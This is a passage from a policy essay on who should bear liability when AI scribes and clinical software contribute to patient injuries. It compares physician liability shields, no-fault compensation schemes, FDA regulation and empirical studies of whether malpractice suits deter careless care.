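A legislature could instead shield signers only from liability for errors they could not have seen. The bookkeeper's doctor was in the room when she mentioned warfarin, and is still the cheapest cost avoider for that omission. For a triage score computed from hidden or stale data, the cheapest cost avoider is the hospital that connected the software to its records or the company that built it. This shield would be narrower than the AMA's but would follow from the AMA's own reasoning, and Calabresi's rule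 would support it.

The KevinMD essayist, though critical of vendors, thinks that how a psychiatrist oversees AI is becoming part of what reasonable care means in 2026. Courts develop that kind of standard by deciding cases about doctors who oversaw AI badly. A broad shield would also bar those cases, so the standard would have to come from elsewhere, such as specialty societies.

### Interests, and the patient's position

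Physicians have an obvious interest in the outcome, and the AMA, which represents them, has objected to more modest duties too. When the federal government proposed in 2022 to make health providers responsible for discrimination by clinical algorithms, the AMA opposed what it called a "sweeping liability proposal". The final rule required physicians to make "reasonable efforts" to identify and reduce such harms, which is roughly what negligence law already requires.

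The other parties also have interests at stake. Hospitals generally want developers and vendors to monitor the systems, because hospitals have trouble finding flaws in a "black box". AdvaMed, the device makers' trade group, is urging the Food and Drug Administration to avoid monitoring requirements that add burdens regardless of a product's risk. In an interview with TechNation, Jesse Ehrenfeld of the AMA objected to putting all the liability on the end user. Each group has a reasonable argument that somebody else is better placed to prevent the harm, but such a claim deserves more weight when it comes from someone who would pay more if it were accepted. Giorgetti and colleagues, who work in law, legal medicine and neuroscience, have less at stake than a trade association and reach a more moderate conclusion, which is to keep the physician's oversight and make sure that hospitals provide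 the conditions for it.

Patients could lose the most if physicians were shielded from liability. The AMA wants manufacturers, vendors and possibly health systems to be held responsible, instead of physicians facing malpractice claims. But a shield removes one defendant without making another liable. In a state that followed the Alabama result, the developer could point to a contract that left the decision to the doctor, the doctor could point to the shield, and the patient might recover nothing. Compulsory insurance wouldn't help, since a liability insurer pays only when its customer is liable. Glenn Cohen, a Harvard law professor and one of Price's co-authors, has also said that a claim against the developer can be hard to prove, Medical Brief reported. To avoid leaving patients worse off, a shield would therefore have to come with matching vendor liability that no license agreement could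 remove.

A liability shield for physicians would also make the purpose of their signature unclear. In June 2026 the AMA described physician oversight as essential whenever AI is used in care, and it wants decision support to give physicians information they can understand and evaluate. Requiring oversight is consistent with a shield if the shield covers only errors that oversight could not have caught. Under a broader shield, patients would see a doctor's name on the note and reasonably assume that the doctor stood behind it, though nobody would be legally responsible for it. The maker of the retinal screening system accepts liability for its product, which is the more honest approach for software that works alone.

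## The case for regulation or no-fault compensation in place of malpractice suits

A liability shield for doctors could leave an injured patient with nobody to sue. One solution is to compensate injured patients without a lawsuit and make a regulator responsible for keeping the software safe. Supporters of this third view think malpractice law is bad at compensating patients and keeping them safe, and that AI will make it worse at both.

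Advocates of these alternatives consider malpractice suits too slow. The bookkeeper's claim could take years, and by then the developer will probably have replaced the version of the scribe that omitted her warfarin. They also consider the outcomes erratic. Sumner's *Health and life insurance as an alternative to malpractice tort law* (2010) cites a review of malpractice trials in which patients won 10–20% of cases with weak evidence of negligence and only half of those with strong evidence. The Niskanen Center, a US think tank that favors no-fault compensation, adds that most medical errors are not negligent, so even a perfectly accurate court would leave most people injured by errors without payment. It also thinks that blame makes clinicians less willing to help others learn from errors, and that suits do little to deter errors. A good deal of US evidence supports the claim about deterrence.

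### How New Zealand and Sweden compensate patients

In a no-fault scheme, patients don't have to show that anyone was careless. New Zealand's scheme, which began in 1974, covers all personal injuries, and in exchange people give up the right to sue for compensation. Holm, Stanton and Bartlett (2021), in *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care*, explain how it handles medical injuries. A public body, the Accident Compensation Corporation, gathers the evidence and sends the patient a written decision, which the patient can appeal. To qualify, the injury must not be a necessary part or ordinary consequence of the treatment, given the patient's health at the time. A levy on earnings and general taxation fund the payments, so the doctor pays nothing toward a particular claim.

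In New Zealand, the bookkeeper would not need an expert to testify that a competent doctor would have chosen another antibiotic. Bleeding into the brain is not an ordinary consequence of treating a bladder infection, so she would probably receive compensation. The cause of the bleed would still matter, since the warfarin alone might have caused it. Holm and colleagues think the New Zealand test is easier to meet than the negligence test, but they concede that showing an outcome was unexpected is similar to proving causation.

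Sweden has had patient insurance since 1975, and the law now requires every care provider to carry it. The regional governments, which run most hospitals, jointly own the main insurer. That insurer generally pays if an experienced specialist could have avoided the injury. The bookkeeper would probably qualify for compensation, because a different antibiotic or a blood test would have prevented the bleed. Swedish patients can still sue, but few do, because they would have to prove negligence.

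Both countries separate compensation from discipline. In New Zealand, a Health and Disability Commissioner investigates complaints and can refer serious cases for disciplinary proceedings. Swedish providers must report serious avoidable injuries to a national inspectorate. A doctor who signs notes without reading them can therefore still be disciplined, but does not pay for the harm. Supporters hope doctors will report mistakes more openly if doing so can't lead to a lawsuit.

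The cost of a no-fault scheme depends largely on how it defines a compensable injury. From 1992 to 2005, New Zealand required patients to show "medical error", which brought fault back into the scheme. Dropping that requirement gave more patients access to compensation and raised the cost. Holm and colleagues say projected cost is the most common reason other countries don't adopt no-fault schemes.

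### Central payment in England

The English NHS still requires patients to prove negligence, but it pays their claims centrally. Hospital trusts, the public bodies that run NHS hospitals, pay yearly contributions into the Clinical Negligence Scheme for Trusts, based partly on the services they provide and their past claims. NHS Resolution manages the scheme, defends the claims and pays the damages. Hospital doctors pay nothing toward claims from their NHS work, and a similar state scheme has covered family doctors since 2019.

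This arrangement puts the cost on the organizations that buy the software and set the schedules, which are the parties for whom the economic argument for liability is strongest. It also lets one body see claims from the whole country. If the same AI scribe left drugs out of notes at three hospitals, NHS Resolution could notice the pattern, whereas three American insurers might each see only one case.

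### What happens to safety

Sumner reports that medical injuries are about equally common in countries with malpractice suits and countries with no-fault schemes. If suits prevented a large share of injuries, the no-fault countries should have noticeably more of them. But countries also differ in their hospitals and in how researchers count injuries, so these comparisons could easily miss a modest effect. The comparisons also don't support the hope that more open reporting makes no-fault care safer.

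Virginia and Florida have no-fault programs for severe neurological injuries at birth. *Evaluative reports on medical malpractice policies in obstetrics* (Cardoso, Zarin and colleagues, 2017) reviewed the research on them. Florida had 196 claims in eight years and Virginia had 30 in nine, too few to show any effect on safety. In another study, Virginia doctors who joined the program performed slightly fewer cesareans than those who did not, but the difference was not statistically significant.

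The English evidence is also inconclusive. The NHS pool came with risk-management standards for hospitals, and between 1995–96 and 2005–06 the share of negligence claims that came from obstetrics and gynecology fell from 28% to 16%. The researchers found no evidence that the standards directly affected the number, severity or type of claims. The share could also have fallen because claims in other specialties grew faster.

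### Why AI may strengthen the case for no-fault

Holm and colleagues, of the University of Manchester's law department, argue that AI adds a new reason to stop looking for fault. They imagine a junior doctor in a busy emergency department who uses new software to assess a patient with chest pain. The software gives condition A a 76% probability, condition B 13%, and several others 11% combined. Condition A fits the symptoms, so she treats it. The patient has one of the unlikely conditions, for which that treatment is dangerous.

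The hospital told the clinician that the software was more accurate than an average cardiologist, so it is hard to call her careless for believing it. As software becomes more accurate, following it becomes more reasonable. Fewer patients will be injured, but those who are will find it harder to prove negligence and get compensation.

Suing the developer might not work either. Some countries' product liability laws may not cover software, and a wrong answer does not show that a program is defective. Suppose two programs each correctly identify 97 of every 100 patients who have a particular cancer, but miss different patients. If one misses a cancer that the other would have caught, that doesn't show it is worse than it should be. In a no-fault scheme, the patient would only have to show that the outcome was unexpected and harmful, and the scheme could pay without anyone establishing why the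 software failed.

*Optimal Medical Liability for AI*, a National Bureau of Economic Research paper, is more optimistic about fault-based lawsuits. It argues that liability for AI errors can work as accident economists intend if the record shows whether harm came from an avoidable software mistake, the disease, or the patient's failure to follow treatment. A detailed log might do this better than a doctor's memory. But if the record is too coarse, the ideal liability rule may be unattainable. Developers help decide what the record contains, and one worried about lawsuits might design a log that reveals little. This is a good reason for a regulator to set the requirements for logs.

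### Who would pay for AI injuries

Several proposals borrow from the US vaccine injury program, which compensates people for rare side effects without a suit against the manufacturer. The Petrie-Flom Center's *Health Care Reform* (2017) suggested a similar program for algorithms, funded by a small percentage of the cost of each medical encounter that uses one. Sie made a fuller case in *Medical AI, Civil Recourse Theory, and No-Fault Compensation* (October 2025). He argues that tort law exists so that people can hold those who wronged them to account. In his view, a patient has no tort claim if nobody breached a duty, and creating one would distort the law. He would compensate these patients from a separate fund, and he does not want the threat of liability to discourage companies from developing medical AI.

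The vaccine program has an official table of injuries for each vaccine, and generally presumes that the vaccine caused a listed injury if symptoms began within a set time. An AI fund would lack such a table because an AI error can lead to almost any injury, so it would have to work out in each case whether the software was involved. It would also treat similar patients differently. If two patients bleed after receiving the same antibiotic, and only one of their doctors consulted software, only that doctor's patient could claim. Hospitals would then have a reason to blame software for their own mistakes. Holm and colleagues accept that a scheme might start with AI errors, but they expect it to cover a growing share of claims and perhaps lead to no-fault compensation for all medical injuries.

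No-fault compensation would also cost more. In the earlier example, 300,000 unread drafts lead to 20 injuries, 15 of which clinicians would have prevented by reading the drafts. If one negligent injury in five leads to payment, malpractice suits compensate three patients and cost $1.5 million, plus perhaps as much again in legal expenses. A fund that paid all 20 patients in full would spend $10 million. New Zealand limits its costs partly by replacing only 80% of lost wages.

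Supporters of malpractice liability object, more basically, that a no-fault scheme removes the financial penalty for carelessness. If every clinic pays the same fee per draft, a doctor who skips reading a draft still saves $6 worth of time, and the fund pays for the $25 of extra expected harm. The vendor's incentive also depends on how the fund sets its fees. Suppose all scribe vendors share the fund's costs equally per draft, and the vendor that could prevent about $42 million of harm with a $2 million improvement has 2% of the market. The improvement would lower that vendor's own fees by only about $0.8 million, so it has no financial reason to make it.

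Logue's proposal in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI* would avoid this problem by making manufacturers and deployers pay for all physical injuries arising from their AI systems, regardless of fault. This would give the vendor an incentive, absent under negligence law, to spend the $2 million. Holm and colleagues suggest that a fund could pay the patient first and then recover the money from a developer whose design caused the harm. Either approach gives vendors a stronger incentive than a flat fee, but someone must still work out what the software did. With Holm and colleagues' approach, the fund would do this instead of the injured patient.

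No-fault compensation would also face a constitutional obstacle in the United States. Sumner says Americans can't simply be made to accept it because the Seventh Amendment guarantees jury trials in civil cases. This somewhat overstates the obstacle because the amendment binds only federal courts, though most states have a similar guarantee. Sumner proposes that patients voluntarily give up the right to sue in return for a combined health and life insurance policy. The insurer would lose money whenever poor care killed a patient or made one sicker, even if nobody noticed the mistake, so it would have good reason to insist on safe software. A patient like the bookkeeper, who survives but can't work, would also need disability insurance.

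### What the FDA covers

Compensation alone doesn't prevent injuries, so most versions of this view also rely on a regulator. In the US this is mainly the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which oversees software only if it meets the legal definition of a medical device. According to the American Hospital Association's *AHA Letter to FDA on AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2025), the FDA had approved more than 1,240 AI-enabled devices, over 96% of them through the 510(k) process. This requires the manufacturer to show that a product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, often without a new clinical trial.

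Congress exempted some decision support from device regulation in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. The American Hospital Association's *AHA Responds to FDA Request for Input* (2026) lists the conditions. The software cannot analyze medical images or signals from diagnostic devices. It must work with medical information and support a professional's decisions, and the professional must be able to review the basis for its recommendations rather than rely primarily on them. In January 2026 the FDA said it would not enforce its device requirements against otherwise exempt software that gives a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate.

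In the bookkeeper's case, the FDA would oversee the program that looked for a bleed on her scan. It generally would not oversee a scribe that only drafted the note, and software that warned about the antibiotic would probably be exempt if it showed the doctor its reasons. Congress exempted such software because it assumed a clinician would check the advice. If malpractice suits ended and the exemption stayed, doctors would have less reason to do the checking that justifies the exemption.

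### What the FDA is considering for generative AI

In August 2026 the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper on software that produces new text or other content, including systems that can carry out tasks on their own. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the agency would judge risk by what the software does, from providing information to acting by itself, and by the consequences of relying on a wrong output. The FDA says testing before release could be a competency assessment loosely modeled on physician training, with benchmark tests followed by confirmation in clinical use.

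The FDA is also asking whether it could accept more uncertainty before release if it monitored products more closely afterward. This might suit software that changes often, but more patients would use a product before anyone knew how often it failed. Covington expects formal policy to take months or years. The agency published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019, and key guidance followed only years later, so a regulator may not be much faster than the courts.

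The FDA has received more than 500 comments, according to *GenAI* from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. Provider groups want the agency to make developers responsible for safety and performance (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*), which resembles what the AMA wants from liability law. The American Hospital Association had already asked for standards requiring vendors to track performance and tell users about problems, noting that the FDA's reporting system has categories for malfunctions, injuries and deaths but none for a model that gradually becomes less accurate as its patients change. Yet the association also wants decision support to remain exempt from monitoring. It argues that such tools may be in use for only a few months and that the agency should concentrate on higher-risk products. That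 exemption would leave much of the software that influences prescribing outside the system the association is asking for.

AdvaMed thinks the FDA already has most of the tools it needs. In earlier comments quoted by RAPS, it called the current framework "likely sufficiently robust" for generative AI. According to MedTech Dive, it has also warned that "duplicative or prescriptive" monitoring requirements could undermine safety and innovation. Companies would bear much of the cost of new rules, but AdvaMed reasonably argues that a low-risk product doesn't need the same surveillance as one that recommends cancer treatment.

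### What regulators may miss

A regulator could measure how often an AI scribe omits a drug name from a set of test recordings. It would have more trouble finding out that one clinic gives its doctors nine seconds to review each draft. A malpractice suit starts with what happened to a particular patient in a particular clinic. The FDA does not regulate the practice of medicine, and some members of an FDA advisory panel on generative AI questioned whether the agency should get involved at all, according to RAPS. One expert there, Peter Elkin of the University at Buffalo, said local governance was probably more important than national.

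Price, who co-wrote the eight liability scenarios, wants regulators to plan for poor oversight by clinicians. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) describes his proposal to test medical AI with minimal clinician supervision, as if no expert were available to catch its mistakes, and then have experts spot-check it once it is in use. An AI scribe that passed such a test would be safer in a rushed clinic, but the test wouldn't give the clinician a reason to slow down.

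Lawsuits can also uncover facts that companies don't report, because the patient's lawyer can demand internal emails, test results and software logs. In 2008, researchers used documents from lawsuits over the painkiller Vioxx to report that employees of its maker, Merck, had drafted studies later published under academics' names. In *A Products Liability Framework for AI*, Sharkey (2024) describes a feedback loop between tort liability and regulation, and thinks the way the two work together for medical products is a good model for AI.

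That loop is weaker in ordinary malpractice cases, because most end in confidential settlements and many never involve the developer. Holm and colleagues suggest a compensation fund that could sue developers. Such a fund could still demand documents, and it would receive many claims about the same product. A legislature could also forbid it to settle in secret.

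## Does the threat of malpractice suits make care safer?

Shielding doctors from malpractice suits, or replacing the suits with a compensation fund, makes care less safe only if the suits were preventing injuries. Researchers have looked for this effect since the 1990s, almost entirely in the United States, where they can compare states that changed their malpractice laws at different times. Most of the care they studied predates clinical AI, but the studies test the assumption behind the economic case for liability, that people who face more legal risk are more careful.

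### Thirty-seven studies of liability and quality

The most thorough review is *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality*, by Mello, Frakes and colleagues (2020). They searched five databases for US studies published between 1990 and November 2019 that related a measure of malpractice risk to a measure of quality and tried to adjust for other differences between places. They screened about 2,000 studies and included 37.

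Those studies measured malpractice risk with available data, such as whether a state had limited damages, how much doctors paid for insurance, how often claims led to payment, and how large the payments were. They measured quality by deaths, readmissions, birth injuries, cancer screening, nursing-home staffing and patient satisfaction. Several used Patient Safety Indicators, a federal agency's list of avoidable hospital injuries that researchers can count from billing records, such as accidental punctures, surgical wounds that reopen, and lungs that collapse because of a procedure. Mello and colleagues excluded studies of cesareans and most diagnostic tests, because doing more of these isn't clearly better care.

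| What researchers measured | Studies | No link between more liability and better care | Some link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstetric care | 16 | 9 | 7 |
| Deaths outside obstetrics | 20 | 15 | 5 |
| Readmissions and avoidable hospital stays | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Other measures, such as safety indicators, screening and patient satisfaction | 12 | 7 | 5 |

The rows add up to more than 37 because some studies used several measures.

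The evidence in the last column is weaker than it looks. Many of these researchers ran dozens of statistical tests and found a link in only a few. Dhankhar and Khan, for example, ran 56 tests on birth outcomes in 2009 and got three significant results, one of which linked more claims to worse outcomes. At the usual 5% threshold, 56 tests would produce about three false positives even if there were no effect.

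Lakdawalla and Seabury estimated that doubling a county's malpractice jury awards per resident was associated with a 2% fall in deaths from all causes. This is hard to believe at face value because medical injuries cause only a small fraction of deaths. If they caused 5% of deaths, the larger awards would have to prevent two in five of those deaths.

Two smaller studies looked at individual doctors instead of states or counties. Carlson and colleagues found that patients rated emergency physicians about 6.5 percentile points higher after a claim against them. Being sued seems to have some effect, though a doctor can become more courteous without becoming safer. The study closest to the problem of AI-drafted notes is from 1994. Entman and colleagues had experts judge the records of 446 obstetric patients, including how well the doctors had documented their care, and found that the judgments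 did not differ with the obstetricians' claims history.

Mello and colleagues conclude that greater liability, at least in its current form, is not associated with better hospital care. They draw no conclusion about care elsewhere, because 28 of the 37 studies covered only hospitals. This gap matters for ambient scribes, which many doctors use in office visits.

### More liability compared with less

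All but one of the 37 studies compared more liability with less. The exception studied military physicians, whom active-duty patients cannot sue. In the other studies, places with "low" liability still had malpractice suits, insurers and lawyers. The review is therefore much better evidence about what happens when a state adds or removes some liability than about what would happen if a state abolished it.

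In the earlier example of the drafted note, a doctor who thinks only about money spends $6 of time to prevent $25 of harm only if he or she expects to bear at least 24% of that harm. Suppose doctors expect to bear 10%. Reading the draft saves them $2.50, so they don't read it, and a damage cap that lowers their expected cost by 30% changes nothing. If they expect to bear 50%, reading saves them $12.50 without the cap and $8.75 with it, so they read the draft either way. A researcher would find no effect of the cap in either case, even though liability prevents no injuries in the first case and, in the second, prevents three-quarters of those that unread drafts would cause.

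Doctors differ in how much they fear a suit, so for some that fear will be only just strong enough to affect their care. A cap on damages should change what those doctors do, and the studies measure that change. If there are few of them, the measured effect will be small whether or not malpractice law matters to everyone else.

Cause and effect are also hard to separate. In an editorial published with the review, Sage and Underhill (2020), *Malpractice Liability and Quality of Care*, point out that 21 of the 37 studies measured legal risk by the number of claims, their cost, or the price of insurance. All three rise when doctors are careless. A county with worse doctors will have more claims, and if the claims also make those doctors somewhat more careful, the two effects could cancel out and hide the benefit. But this can't fully explain why 15 studies found no link between legal risk and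 deaths outside obstetrics, because nine of them used changes in the law, which are less open to this objection.

In their editorial, Sage and Underhill also doubt that doctors know the law well enough to respond to it. Many state reforms are subtle, and doctors learn about malpractice from rumor, insurance bills and the campaigns of interest groups. The review combined subtle reforms with blunter measures, which may have made it less likely to find an effect. Even so, Sage and Underhill think the review answered its question convincingly.

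Mello and colleagues offer a different explanation, which may matter more for AI. The threat of a suit can only affect precautions that people consciously choose, and some errors are momentary lapses. Doctors choose whether to open a draft and read it, but they mostly don't choose whether they notice a missing word halfway down the third page. Liability might therefore persuade doctors to read their drafts without much reducing the errors they miss.

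### Five states that capped damages

The best evidence that liability prevents injuries comes from Florida, Georgia, Illinois, South Carolina and Texas, which capped damages for pain and suffering between 2003 and 2005. Zabinski and Black (2022), in *The deterrent effect of tort law*, examined whether hospital patients in those states then suffered more preventable injuries.

They used a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose, with invented numbers, that injuries per 10,000 patients rise from 100 to 115 in states with new caps and from 100 to 103 in states without them over the same years. They would attribute the extra 12 injuries per 10,000 patients to the caps, assuming that injuries would otherwise have changed by the same amount in both groups.

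The actual increase was about that size. Nora Freeman Engstrom (2015), reviewing a working-paper version for the online legal journal Jotwell, reported a 10–15% rise in a broad range of preventable injuries, compared with 26 control states. In a later version that Mello and colleagues examined, caps raised the share of patients who suffered any of the safety events by 0.16 percentage points, or about one more patient in every 625. The rise was statistically significant in 62 of the 93 tests on non-fatal injuries outside obstetrics. Those tests overlap, so they aren't 62 independent confirmations, but chance alone would produce far fewer significant results.

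Deaths did not clearly rise after the caps. Zabinski and Black think hospitals and doctors made more mistakes, but usually not ones serious enough to kill. They also found that safety declined gradually, as it would if hospitals let their safety programs shrink over several budgets or doctors slowly dropped safe habits. The gradual decline might also explain why earlier researchers, who often looked only at the years just after a reform, found no effect.

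Four objections deserve weight:

- Something else may have changed in the same five states at the same time, as Zabinski and Black concede. Black and Zabinski's 2015 working paper tests the reliability of the result with randomization, which in general means reassigning the caps to states at random and checking how often a result as large appears. This guards against luck but not against another cause that the five states shared.
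- The injury counts come from billing records, which miss many injuries. If hospitals in the five states began to record complications more fully, safety would appear to fall when it hadn't.
- Caps may change who is in the hospital. Doctors who fear suits may admit some patients who don't really need a bed. After a cap they may admit fewer of them, which leaves a sicker group of patients who suffer more complications even if care is just as good. Mello and colleagues think selection of this kind is more likely to create false evidence of deterrence than to hide a real effect.
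- Insurance spares most doctors the cost of an award, so it is odd that a cap would change what they do. The oddity shrinks if hospitals were responding, since hospitals bear more of their own claims. But a comparison of states can't separate the two.

None of these objections shows that the result is wrong. It comes from one study of one round of reforms, which found an unusually consistent pattern, and many other studies have found weak or null results.

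### Why researchers reach different answers

Frakes, who co-wrote the 2020 review, and Anupam Jena of Harvard Medical School found no evidence that damage caps made care worse (Frakes and Jena, 2016). They looked at deaths among patients with conditions such as heart attack and stroke, hospital stays that good outpatient care should prevent, injuries to mothers in childbirth, and cancer screening. In their 2014 working paper, *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality?*, deaths in the hospital rose by 0.8% after a cap and injuries to mothers fell by 2.2%, but neither change was statistically different from zero. Even at the pessimistic end of the margin of error, hospital measures would have worsened by only 4–7%.

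Frakes and Jena's results don't necessarily contradict Zabinski and Black's, because the two teams mostly counted different things. Frakes and Jena left out surgical injuries, because caps might affect who has surgery, and used only the childbirth injuries from the list of safety indicators. Zabinski and Black found a 7% rise in injuries to mothers during vaginal births. That is within Frakes and Jena's margin of error for injuries to mothers, which ran from a fall of 16% to a rise of 15% when they allowed for a separate trend in each state.

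Injuries from AI-drafted notes may be very rare, which would make them hard to study. In the running example, reading a draft cuts the risk of injury from one in 15,000 to one in 60,000. If stronger liability persuaded one doctor in ten to start reading, injuries would fall from about 67 to 62 per million drafts. Even a perfectly controlled experiment would need roughly 40 million drafts in each group to have a good chance of detecting that difference. Yet the change would be worth about $1.90 per draft after paying for the doctors' time, or $76 million over 40 million drafts. Researchers may need to pool patients and types of injury to see any effect on rare events, according to a report by the UCLA Center for Health Policy Research (2022) on California's damage cap.

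Researchers also measure the law coarsely. Most record only whether a state has a cap, although California's was $250,000 and Wisconsin's $750,000. If California's cap had kept up with inflation, it would have been $1.257 million by the end of 2021. The law therefore became harsher on patients every year, but the usual yes-or-no measure stayed the same. Frakes and Jena tried to correct for such differences by estimating how much each cap would cut a typical verdict, and still found no significant effect.

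The newest review, Courtemanche and Garuccio's *How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?* (2026), covers more than 100 findings on every kind of malpractice reform. The two economists conclude that caps on damages for pain and suffering do not generally harm patients. The Kentucky Hospital Association funded the work, and hospitals pay less when damages are lower, though the economists say the views are their own. The main weakness, which they acknowledge, is that a null result may mean either that caps do no harm or that the study was too imprecise to tell, and there is often no objective way to decide which.

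Their tally for care outside obstetrics has two results linking damage caps to better outcomes and two linking them to worse ones. Both better outcomes are for accidental deaths that didn't involve vehicles, an odd measure of hospital care. The worse outcomes are the increase in injuries found by Zabinski and Black and the increase in deaths from medical and surgical complications found by Cotet in 2012. These are much closer to the harm a careless clinician would cause. On that reading, the direct measures give some support to the idea that liability deters careless care, while overall deaths barely change with caps.

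Studies since 2021 have not settled the question. Panthöfer found in 2022 that doctors in states with caps on damages prescribed fewer antibiotics, without more hospital admissions for the conditions that antibiotics prevent. Cano-Urbina and Montanera found in 2023 that fetal alcohol syndrome became less common after caps, but the syndrome depends far more on drinking in pregnancy than on fear of a lawsuit. In *What are the health consequences associated with differences in medical malpractice liability laws?* (2022), Chen and colleagues studied Medicare patients with broken shoulders. According to Courtemanche and Garuccio, surgery succeeded more often in states with malpractice reforms, but more patients died after it. That study compares states that differ in many other ways, so I would put little weight on either finding.

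Courtemanche and Garuccio raise a more technical problem with many older studies, which pool states that adopted caps in different years and so use the early adopters as part of the comparison group for the later ones. If caps make care worse gradually, care in the early states is still getting worse when the later states adopt, so the later states' decline looks smaller than it is. This problem should affect Zabinski and Black's study less, because its five states adopted caps within about two years of one another and it had 26 comparison states without new caps.

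Researchers don't agree on which reforms reduce liability. Under joint and several liability, a patient injured by two defendants can collect the whole award from either one, usually the richer. Many states now limit some or all defendants to their own share. Courtemanche and Garuccio count six results in which birth outcomes improved after such a reform, three in which they didn't change and none in which they got worse. Mello and colleagues treat this kind of improvement as evidence against deterrence, because the reform limits what defendants owe. But a doctor who used to rely on the hospital to pay the whole award may face more risk once each party owes only its own share. If so, the improvement is evidence for deterrence. The same question will come up when a doctor, a hospital and an AI vendor have all contributed to one injury.

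### Raising the standard instead of the damages

Almost all of this research is about how much liability doctors face. In their 2015 draft, Frakes and Jena complain that researchers talk about liability "pressure" without asking "pressure to do what?" Most reforms have changed only damages, which work like the fine for speeding, and not the standard of care, which works like the speed limit.

American courts have traditionally deferred to custom, which lets doctors set their own legal standard of care. Suppose reading every AI draft is worthwhile, but most doctors underestimate the danger and skim. Expert witnesses will testify, truthfully, that competent doctors skim. A doctor who skims is then safe from liability however large the awards are, so doubling the awards puts pressure only on the few who don't even skim. Capping awards would also change little, because most doctors already do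 what the law requires for reasons other than liability.

The exception is that doctors who aren't sure how a jury will judge the customary practice may do a little more than their colleagues do, to be safe. Frakes and Jena call this guesswork and doubt that it can raise quality much, because the law doesn't indicate what would be better.

The 2015 draft used an older reform to study what happens when the legal standard of care itself changes. States once judged doctors by the customs of their own locality. Most states switched to a national standard over the second half of the twentieth century, about 16 of them during the period the draft covers, 1977–2005. The switch raised the legal standard where local care had been worse than average and arguably lowered it where local care had been better.

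Care improved a great deal in the states that started out worse. Frakes and Jena report that hospital deaths from the selected conditions fell by 7.6%, avoidable hospital stays by 54.5%, injuries to mothers by 39.6% and preventable delivery complications by 40.3%. These percentages are somewhat too high because they come straight from estimates on a logarithmic scale. After proper conversion, the fall is about 42% for avoidable stays and about 33% for each of the two childbirth measures. Frakes and Jena estimate that the switch closed about half of the gap in injuries to mothers between these states and the country as a whole.

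Care mostly did not get worse in the states where it started out better. Delivery complications rose by about 11% and hospital deaths by about 5%, but most of the rise in deaths came before the law changed.

Two findings suggest that the states with the worst results did not improve only because unusually bad results tend to improve anyway. Those states were not already catching up before they switched, and the better states did not slip by about as much as the worse ones gained, as they should have if results were drifting back toward the average. But the number of states is small, and once Frakes and Jena allowed for separate state trends, the improvements in deaths and in injuries to mothers were no longer statistically significant. I find the result persuasive on the direction of the effect, but I would not rely on its size.

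The 2020 review lists this study among those with no evidence of deterrence. That is accurate for the damage reforms, which the review was designed to count, but it leaves out the finding that matters most for AI.

### A standard for checking AI

The standard of care for reviewing AI drafts is still mostly undefined. Nobody can tell a family doctor with confidence whether reasonable care means reading every line, checking the drug list, or glancing at the summary. Raising or lowering damages now changes the penalty for failing to meet a standard that doctors can't yet identify. Some doctors will check too much, and many will do what their colleagues do.

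In states that defer to custom, skimming could legally count as competent care once doctors have done it routinely for a few years. The risk is lower in states that judge doctors by what is reasonable.

Frakes and Jena's results suggest that a clear, demanding rule would improve safety more than larger awards would. A specialty society might say that a doctor must confirm the medicines and allergies in an AI draft with the patient before signing. At the rate used earlier, 20 seconds of a doctor's time costs $1. If the check prevented even half of the harm that a full reading would, it would save $12.50. It would also have caught the bookkeeper's missing warfarin. A court could fairly easily verify that the doctor had done the check if the software recorded a confirmation for each item.

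The comparison with the old reform is imperfect. Doctors who had to meet a national standard could copy what doctors elsewhere were already doing, and that care was measurably better. No region's clinicians are known to check AI output well, so whoever writes the rule has to find out what kind of checking works. Courts can also tell far more easily whether a doctor ordered a test than whether a doctor paid attention.

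It is also uncertain whether fear of suits produced the improvement. Frakes and Jena think the new standards may have worked by informing doctors that better practice existed. Doctors don't unlearn what they know when the legal requirement loosens, which would explain why care in the better states mostly held up. If so, a professional body could get much of the benefit by publishing good guidance, even in a country like New Zealand, where patients can't sue for compensation.

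The same persistence could waste money as the software improves. Once scribes are reliable enough that two minutes of reading prevents only $5 of harm, $1 less than the reading costs, a rule that requires full reading would waste $200,000 a year in a hospital whose doctors sign 200,000 drafts. If doctors keep old habits of checking as they kept old habits of treatment, relaxing the rule won't end the waste quickly. A rule that covers only the items the software most often gets wrong would cost less and be easier to revise.

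## How many negligent injuries lead to a claim, and who pays?

In the running example, reading an AI-drafted note costs $6 of a doctor's time and prevents $25 of expected harm. A doctor who thinks only about money will read it only if the chance that a negligent injury leads to payment, multiplied by the share of the payment the doctor bears, exceeds 24%. American studies suggest that the chance of payment is roughly one in ninety, far lower than the earlier guesses of a half and a fifth.

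### From injury to claim

The best evidence on how often injured patients file claims comes from the Harvard Medical Practice Study of patients in New York State hospitals in 1984. The researchers reviewed about 30,000 randomly chosen medical records for injuries caused by medical care rather than by the patient's illness. They found such injuries in 3.7% of hospital stays and attributed a little over a quarter of the injuries to negligence, so about 1% of stays involved a negligent injury.

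Localio, Lawthers and Brennan (1991) then matched the patients' records with statewide files of malpractice claims. Of the 280 patients with negligent injuries, eight had filed a claim. After weighting the sample to represent the whole state, they estimated that 1.53% of negligent injuries led to a claim, with a margin of error from 0 to 3.2%. The estimate is based on only eight claims, but even at the top of that range, about 97 of every 100 negligently injured patients never claimed.

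A cruder comparison gives a higher figure. The researchers estimated that New York hospitals caused 27,179 negligent injuries that year, and patients filed 3,570 claims, or roughly one for every eight injuries. Localio and colleagues warn that this overstates a patient's chance of claiming, because most claims in their sample did not involve what the reviewers judged to be a negligent injury. The Doctors Company, in *Harvard Study Continues to Distort Healthcare Quality Debate*, stresses that the reviewers found no medical injury in 26 of the 51 claims. It insures doctors, so it has an interest in making claims look unfounded, but the mismatch between claims and negligent injuries is real. This mismatch also weakens deterrence, because doctors have less reason to be careful if careful doctors are often sued and careless ones usually aren't.

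The New York study is old and covers only hospitals. But Studdert, Mello and colleagues (2006), in *Claims, Errors, and Compensation Payments in Medical Malpractice Litigation*, treat it as established that the great majority of negligently injured patients do not sue, citing both that study and later research from Utah and Colorado.

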